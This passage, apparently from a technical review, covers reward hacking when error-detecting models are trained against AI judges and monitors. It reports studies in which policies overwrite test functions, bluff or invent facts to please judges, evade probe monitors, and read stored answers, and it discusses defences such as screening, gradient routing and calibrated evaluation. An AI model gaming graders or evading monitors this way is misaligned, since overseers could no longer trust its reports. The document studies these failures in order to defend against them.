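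Even with the limit, the critic learned to use bold text and capital letters and to quibble about the wording of problems. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for doing so. Kenton's team describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

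Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. An error detector's job is much more like the critic's than the solver's, so a developer can't discard the critic. Rewarding a detector for persuading a judge that code is faulty would encourage it to bluff in the same way.

In a more relevant side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on fixed solutions with known answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or its votes were noisy. A developer who has gold verdicts should therefore reward the detector for matching them, and use the judge only to grade what they don't cover.

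Debate could still help to grade explanations. The detector would write a bug report, and an opponent would argue that the bug isn't real or that the report doesn't identify it. The opponent could expose a vague report of a deadlock by asking which call waits for which lock. But the opponent might also learn to persuade the judge to reject true reports of deadlocks. The detector might then stop reporting deadlocks, as Yue and Vance's models stopped answering questions that a strict judge graded incorrectly.

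Debate takes considerably more compute to train, though the finished model takes no more to run. Every solution needs a critique, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues also had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so debate took more steps to reach its peak. Separate models for the two roles would avoid interference between them but double the memory.

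### Penalising or dropping flagged rollouts

A monitor is a separate classifier that flags rollouts that seem to game the reward. The training program can subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward or drop the rollout from the update (screening). Penalising flagged rollouts can select for hacking that the monitor does not flag.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured how often monitors fail. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the function that tests its code. They ran each setting ten times, with a KL penalty throughout. One monitor was a judge, Qwen3 235B, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations instead of its output.

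With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. Several judges that were about equally accurate on a fixed test set before training performed very differently once the policy was training against them. The trained model solved 19.4% of problems honestly when GLM 5.1 was the judge, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

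A second judge would not have been a reliable check either. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%.

#### How accurate a monitor has to be

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose errors were purely random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

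Their rewards show how much accuracy such a monitor needs. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor is right with probability a, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 3a

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns

0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

Honest work therefore pays better when

a > 1 − s/2

If the policy solves 35% of problems, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, for example, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The required accuracy rises to more than 90% if the policy solves only 20% of problems, and falls to about 76% if it solves 49%.

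This helps explain why they also found more hacking on harder problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked on a set of problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six in ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later. For a detector, the calculation suggests adding bugs that it can already find fairly often, or improving it with SFT before RL.

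#### Too little pressure and too much

A small penalty, or a monitor that seldom flagged anything, did not stop the hacking. A large penalty could instead lead the model to write only wrong answers that satisfied the monitor. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty rose with the monitor's score, up to a maximum of twice the reward for a correct answer.

Screening puts less pressure on the policy, because a dropped rollout is neither rewarded nor punished. With a probe as the monitor, screening prevented the policy from changing its internal activations to avoid detection, though hacks that the probe had always missed still got through. With a judge as the monitor, screening did not help. Screening also wastes data and increases the share of undetected hacks in the update. Ten undetected hacks among 256 rollouts make up 4% of the update, but 8% if the monitor drops half of the rollouts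 and misses those ten.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They used easier problems, made the monitors flag more readily, and either chose a more capable judge or replaced the probe's penalty with screening. In one task, the policy answered patients' questions and could earn reward by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The changes cut hacking there by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

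The other task was writing short biographies, which were rewarded for the number of facts as well as their accuracy. The policy gamed this reward by inventing facts, much as a detector might invent faults to lengthen its list. The original judge had no effect on the gaming, while the improved set-up reduced it by 86 points. The probe reduced it by only 9 points, because it caught about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. These results are encouraging for detectors, but the judge needed to be both capable and strict, and a strict judge will also punish some true reports.

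### Confining what the policy learns from flagged rollouts

Gradient routing lets the policy learn from flagged rollouts but confines what it learns from them to parameters that the developer later deletes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general method, in which a rule sets which parameters each training example can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to reward hacking in a version called GRAFT.

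GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active when the policy generates rollouts. Each rollout updates both adapters unless a monitor flags it, in which case it updates only the forget adapter, at twice the usual strength. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter. The flag never changes a rollout's reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for avoiding the monitor.

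GRPO normally compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean, but GRAFT uses the mean of the unflagged rollouts. Suppose a group has four flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one honest success with a reward of 1, and three honest failures with a reward of 0. The group's mean is 0.625, so the honest success is 0.375 above it and each failure is 0.625 below. The retain adapter, which learns only from the four honest rollouts, would get mostly negative signals. The mean of the unflagged rollouts is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below, and the signals sum to zero.

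Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, the number game from Khalifa and colleagues' study, with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned some cheating during SFT. Their monitor caught every case of one kind of cheating and missed all other kinds.

| Model | Rollouts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.7% |
| RL with a penalty for flagged rollouts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
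| GRAFT before removing the forget adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after removing it | 1.6% |

The penalised model no longer cheated in ways the monitor could detect, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought it was honest. GRAFT also improved the share of problems solved honestly by 16 to 19 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). The version without routing shows that deleting some parameters isn't enough by itself.

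GRAFT also prevented cheating that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues suggest this happened because once the policy can earn full reward through detectable cheating, other ways of cheating bring no further advantage, so it doesn't develop them. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some smaller experiments where undetectable cheating continued throughout training.

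#### Where routing fails

Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks, such as adding numbers or naming the colour of an object, with extra reward for an unwanted habit. GRAFT reduced the habit more than penalties or screening did, but it often left the model worse at the task. This may be partly because honest rollouts update both adapters, so removing the forget adapter also removes some of the skill. In a harder version of one task, the policy cheated on every prompt, which left no honest successes to learn from, and penalties did slightly better than GRAFT.

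The result also depends on what the monitor can detect. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable forms of the habit on the addition task, the finished model showed the habit about 60% of the time. A developer would not know in advance which case applied.

Inoculation prompting is an alternative to GRAFT that needs fewer resources. The developer tells the policy during training that cheating is acceptable or wanted, then removes the instruction once training ends. On Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both cheating and problem-solving when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, but GRAFT did better when all of them did.

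The post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* used directions in a model's activations to decide what to route. In a simple setting, routing suppressed cheating even when the direction came from an irrelevant contrast between vampires and werewolves. Good results on easy tests may therefore be weak evidence that the routing signal identifies cheating.

GRAFT adds little compute apart from the monitor. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two adapters together added 0.7% more parameters. Ward and colleagues also generated about 6% more rollouts, on a separate programming task, with only the retain adapter active, so that the model would still work after they removed the other adapter. Leaving this step out made no clear difference on Countdown-Code, but it reduced performance to almost nothing on two of the six simple tasks.

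The monitors in these RL experiments were simple programs with deliberate blind spots, and a judge acting as the monitor might make less predictable mistakes. A monitor for an error detector could flag reports that name no specific fault. Deleting the forget adapter would also remove subtler kinds of vagueness only if the model had learned them in that adapter.

The method also works in SFT, where it could limit the damage from bad example reports. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding agents' runs, half of which contained cheating, and routed only a fifth of the cheating runs. When they instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained only one model with each method.

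## Measuring a detector when the metric is also a judge

None of these defences is certain to work, so the developer still has to test the finished detector. If the model that gave the rewards also grades that test, the results can't show whether the detector is any good. A detector that learned to write vague reports because the judge accepts them will write them on the test items too, and the judge will accept them again, so gaming the judge will raise the test score as if the detector had improved.

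Keeping the test items out of training doesn't help, because the detector has learned the judge's tendencies, which are the same on new items. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school arithmetic with GRPO and no KL penalty. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results before training and after 150 steps. The first two percentage columns cover held-out problems. The last covers sampled answers, and its later figure is an average over steps 101 to 150.

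| Source of the reward | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3B judge | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7B judge | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 7B judge | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% | – |

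In all four judged runs, a developer who looked only at the judge's acceptance rate would have reported an improvement. The larger policy was capable of improving, since it gained about 5 points on a bigger test when it was rewarded for correct answers. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with that reward, so the 7B judge may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat.

Published work sometimes uses the same judge for training and evaluation, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) does. The paper reports that scores on held-out questions rose along with the training reward. This is evidence that the model didn't just memorise the training questions, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to game the judge. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare the judge's scores with those of human graders or another judge.

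### When a different judge helps

Regrading with a second judge takes little work and is sometimes informative. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 with the judge used in training, but only from 0.772 to 0.795 with a model from another company. The number of perfect answers out of 81 rose from 21 to 30 with the training judge and from 25 to 26 with the other, so much of the apparent gain depended on the choice of judge. A second judge can also show a larger gain. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found a gain of 0.069 with its own judge and 0.129 with one from another model family, though on only 12 tasks.

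A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two judges can share a weakness, as when the elaborate refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-4.1. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far judges share such weaknesses. A 4-billion-parameter model answered arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

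Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training, and found that the policy had learned to make mistakes that looked right to them too. A Gemma model accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%, and a Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even a panel that required the original judge, Gemma and Llama all to agree accepted 55%, up from 44%.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. This worked because the judge could solve nearly all the problems. For an error detector, the equivalent would be a judge that searches for the bug on its own before it reads the detector's report. This check would only be as good as the judge's ability to find bugs.

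Adding more judges gives less protection than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth from ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a ρ of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their ρ was 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar estimate for another panel. These figures come from ordinary answers, but training can push a policy towards mistakes that many judges miss. A developer should therefore also check whether a panel accepts known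 exploits, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends.

The choice of judge also depends on which model wrote the training examples. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that the bias is stronger for smaller students. If Claude wrote the reports that a detector was trained to imitate during SFT, a Claude model is a poor choice for the final grader, even if that model gave none of the rewards.

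### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people grade some of the same reports as the judge, the developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. Let t be the true share of correct reports, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct reports it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong reports it accepts). The share of all reports it accepts is

p = ts + (1 − t)f

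and solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

Since 1978, epidemiologists have corrected for the errors of an imperfect test when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to judge models. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct reports (its sensitivity) and 20% of incorrect ones (its false-positive rate). If it accepts 60% of a detector's reports, the estimated share that are correct is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%.

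The correction assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same on the new reports as on those that people graded. It still works if the share of correct reports changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but not if the error rates change. Training against a judge tends to raise f, as it did in every row of Wang's table that has a judge. If f has risen to 0.40, the same 60% implies a true rate of 0.20 / 0.55, or about 0.36.

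Correcting with outdated judge error rates can even make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose the detector's true rate was 0.40 before RL, so that the judge accepted 50% of its reports. After RL, the judge accepts 60%. The old error rates give a corrected estimate of 0.53, but the true rate has fallen to 0.36. The mistake can't be detected from the estimate alone, because 0.53 is a plausible rate.

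*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by s − f, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. A detector after RL is also a different model from the one before, so each needs its own estimate of the judge's error rates.

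People therefore have to grade a sample of the trained detector's reports. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small set of trusted labels for each new policy to test whether the calibrated judge is right on average. If it isn't, the developer must recalibrate it or make no claim about the policy's average score. The calibration passed for three policies and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, which the judge overrated by 0.31. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests the procedure but not whether the judge agrees with people.

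The sample can be small. About 80 reports from the detector in the example would include about 50 wrong ones, enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.40 from 0.20. *PROBE* (2026) used a judge to look for policy violations in agents' runs, and the same judge had given rewards in training. Two people checked 208 of its decisions and disagreed on one. The judge had flagged 77% of the cases, while the people found violations in 20%. Its s − f was about 0.17, so correcting its scores would have multiplied any error in them by about six. *PROBE* instead rescored every method with fixed rules.

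The human grades may make the judge unnecessary for the final figure. With 1,000 judged reports and 200 human grades, half of them on right reports and half on wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07 around the 0.53 and ±0.13 around the 0.36. If people instead graded 200 random reports from the trained detector and counted the correct ones, the interval would be about ±0.07 in both cases. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on a chatbot benchmark and found none good enough to beat human grades alone, though one of the seven was good enough on an easier benchmark.

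Commercial judges also change when their owners update them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) repeats its checks after each update. It keeps the old acceptance threshold unless that threshold no longer meets the original rule, because recalculating the threshold every time would let one or two test items change it.

### A judge tuned to agree with people

Tuning a judge until it agrees with people may not remove the need for repeated audits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a company that tried this with self-improving agents, whose instructions a language model rewrites to raise a judge's score. One judge rated the code in a directory from 1 to 5. After tuning, it gave exactly the reference rating for 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 41% for the other 39.

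Some of this gap may come from the labels, because senior engineers rated only the 15 directories and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model. Still, a drop this large suggests that the judge was fitted to its tuning cases, and quoting the 80% would have badly overstated its reliability.

Rewriting the rating criteria over four rounds did not improve agreement on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Similarly, in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, putting the reason before the verdict raised three models' accuracy by an average of 8 points. This change is easy to make, but judges still make many errors with it.

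In the contract-review part of Wahi's system, a judge compared the agent's reasons with a human reviewer's. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords and rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. This happened without training any parameters, so a developer who only tries prompts and keeps the best-scoring one can run into the same problem.

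The testing program can also report improvements that aren't real. One rewrite deleted the rating criteria, and the program could no longer read the judge's replies. It replaced each missing rating with a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken prompt won. In another case, agents with file access found stored answers and passed all 47 test cases, compared with 32 without access. One case exposed the cheating because no honest analysis could produce its absurd reference answer. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, which is sensible for any detector that can browse files. Most of the test suites were small and each result comes from one run, but these failures don't depend on small statistical differences.

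### Base rates

Even perfect grading can give a misleading precision if the test set has too many faulty items. Take a detector that finds 80% of errors and flags 10% of clean items:

| Share of items that are faulty | Real errors flagged, per 1,000 items | False alarms, per 1,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If one item in twenty is faulty and the developer wants at least half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 4%.

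*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 warnings from a conventional bug-finding tool at Tencent. Of these, 328 were false alarms, and developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. At that rate, checking the false alarms in the 5% row would take between 24 and 48 minutes for every real error found.

Accuracy has a related problem. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-using agents on a benchmark where most runs fail. A judge that tended to accept runs had lower accuracy than a rule that always answers "fail".

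The test set needs enough clean items to measure the false-positive rate. Ten false alarms on 100 clean items are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. If one item in twenty is faulty, precision could then be between 19% and 46%. A hundred false alarms on 1,000 clean items would narrow that precision range to between 26% and 34%.

### A minimum protocol

A trustworthy evaluation needs held-out errors whose gold labels come from people or from running the work, not from the judge. Someone should also check the labels. Each pair in Mahmud's test has one hardware module that passes its simulation and one that fails. Six of the original 120 "buggy" modules were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the tested models seemed to miss.

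Some of the errors should be natural. When twelve models checked the same 42 designs, they missed real bugs in 28 of 504 verdicts but inserted bugs in only 9 of 504. Mahmud's significance test treats the 504 verdicts as independent, though they concern only 42 designs and models tend to make the same mistakes, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. Still, ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than inserted ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its inserted bugs from real ones. But an inserted bug that looks natural may still be easier to find, so the developer should report recall separately for natural and inserted errors.

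The test should include clean items at a realistic rate. Alternatively, the developer can measure recall on faulty items and the false-positive rate on clean ones, then calculate precision for the expected share of errors. The clean items must resemble those in actual use. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules, so it would have looked excellent if the test had contained only faulty modules.

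If a detector explains its findings, people should check the explanations too. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but gave the real defect for only 41%. Language models did most of the grading in this audit, but they saw both versions of each module and the failed simulation, which made their job much easier than reviewing the code alone.

The test set should include at least one kind of work that is absent from training. Rahman and colleagues held out agents' scientific work for this purpose. SWE-check trailed Claude on Cognition's own code, which shows that a test on familiar data can hide a detector's weaknesses.

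Developers should repeat training with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy differed by 7.7 points between runs with identical settings, more than any change to the data or method had achieved. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Few developers can do that many runs, but they can avoid claiming a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run. The 7.7-point spread comes from one 35-billion-parameter model, so developers should measure the spread for their own detector.

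During training, the developer should plot the judge's score beside gold accuracy at regular checkpoints, along with the judge's false-positive rate if there are enough graded reports. A widening gap between the judge's score and gold accuracy is the clearest sign of gaming. *VeriFine* (2026) automates this comparison. When the judge's reward keeps rising but a separate evaluator built on human annotations shows little progress, the system collects outputs from the latest policy for people to review.

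Gold accuracy has to be measured on held-out items, with the detector generating reports the same way it will in use. In one of Wang's settings, the policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. When the policy always chose its most likely next token, the gain was only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made its random samples more like its usual answer. A developer who plotted accuracy on the training rollouts would have seen what looked like rapid learning, even with gold labels.

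The last part is a downstream test, which measures whether the reports help with a later task. One option is to use them to select among candidate runs, as Scout did. For a detector of code bugs, the developer could give each report to a coding agent and test whether the agent fixes the bug. A capable agent might find the bug without help, so the comparison should include runs with no report and runs with a report about a different item. If vague reports of a "possible concurrency problem" lead to no more fixes than reports about other files, the detector hasn't helped, even if the judge scored its reports highly.
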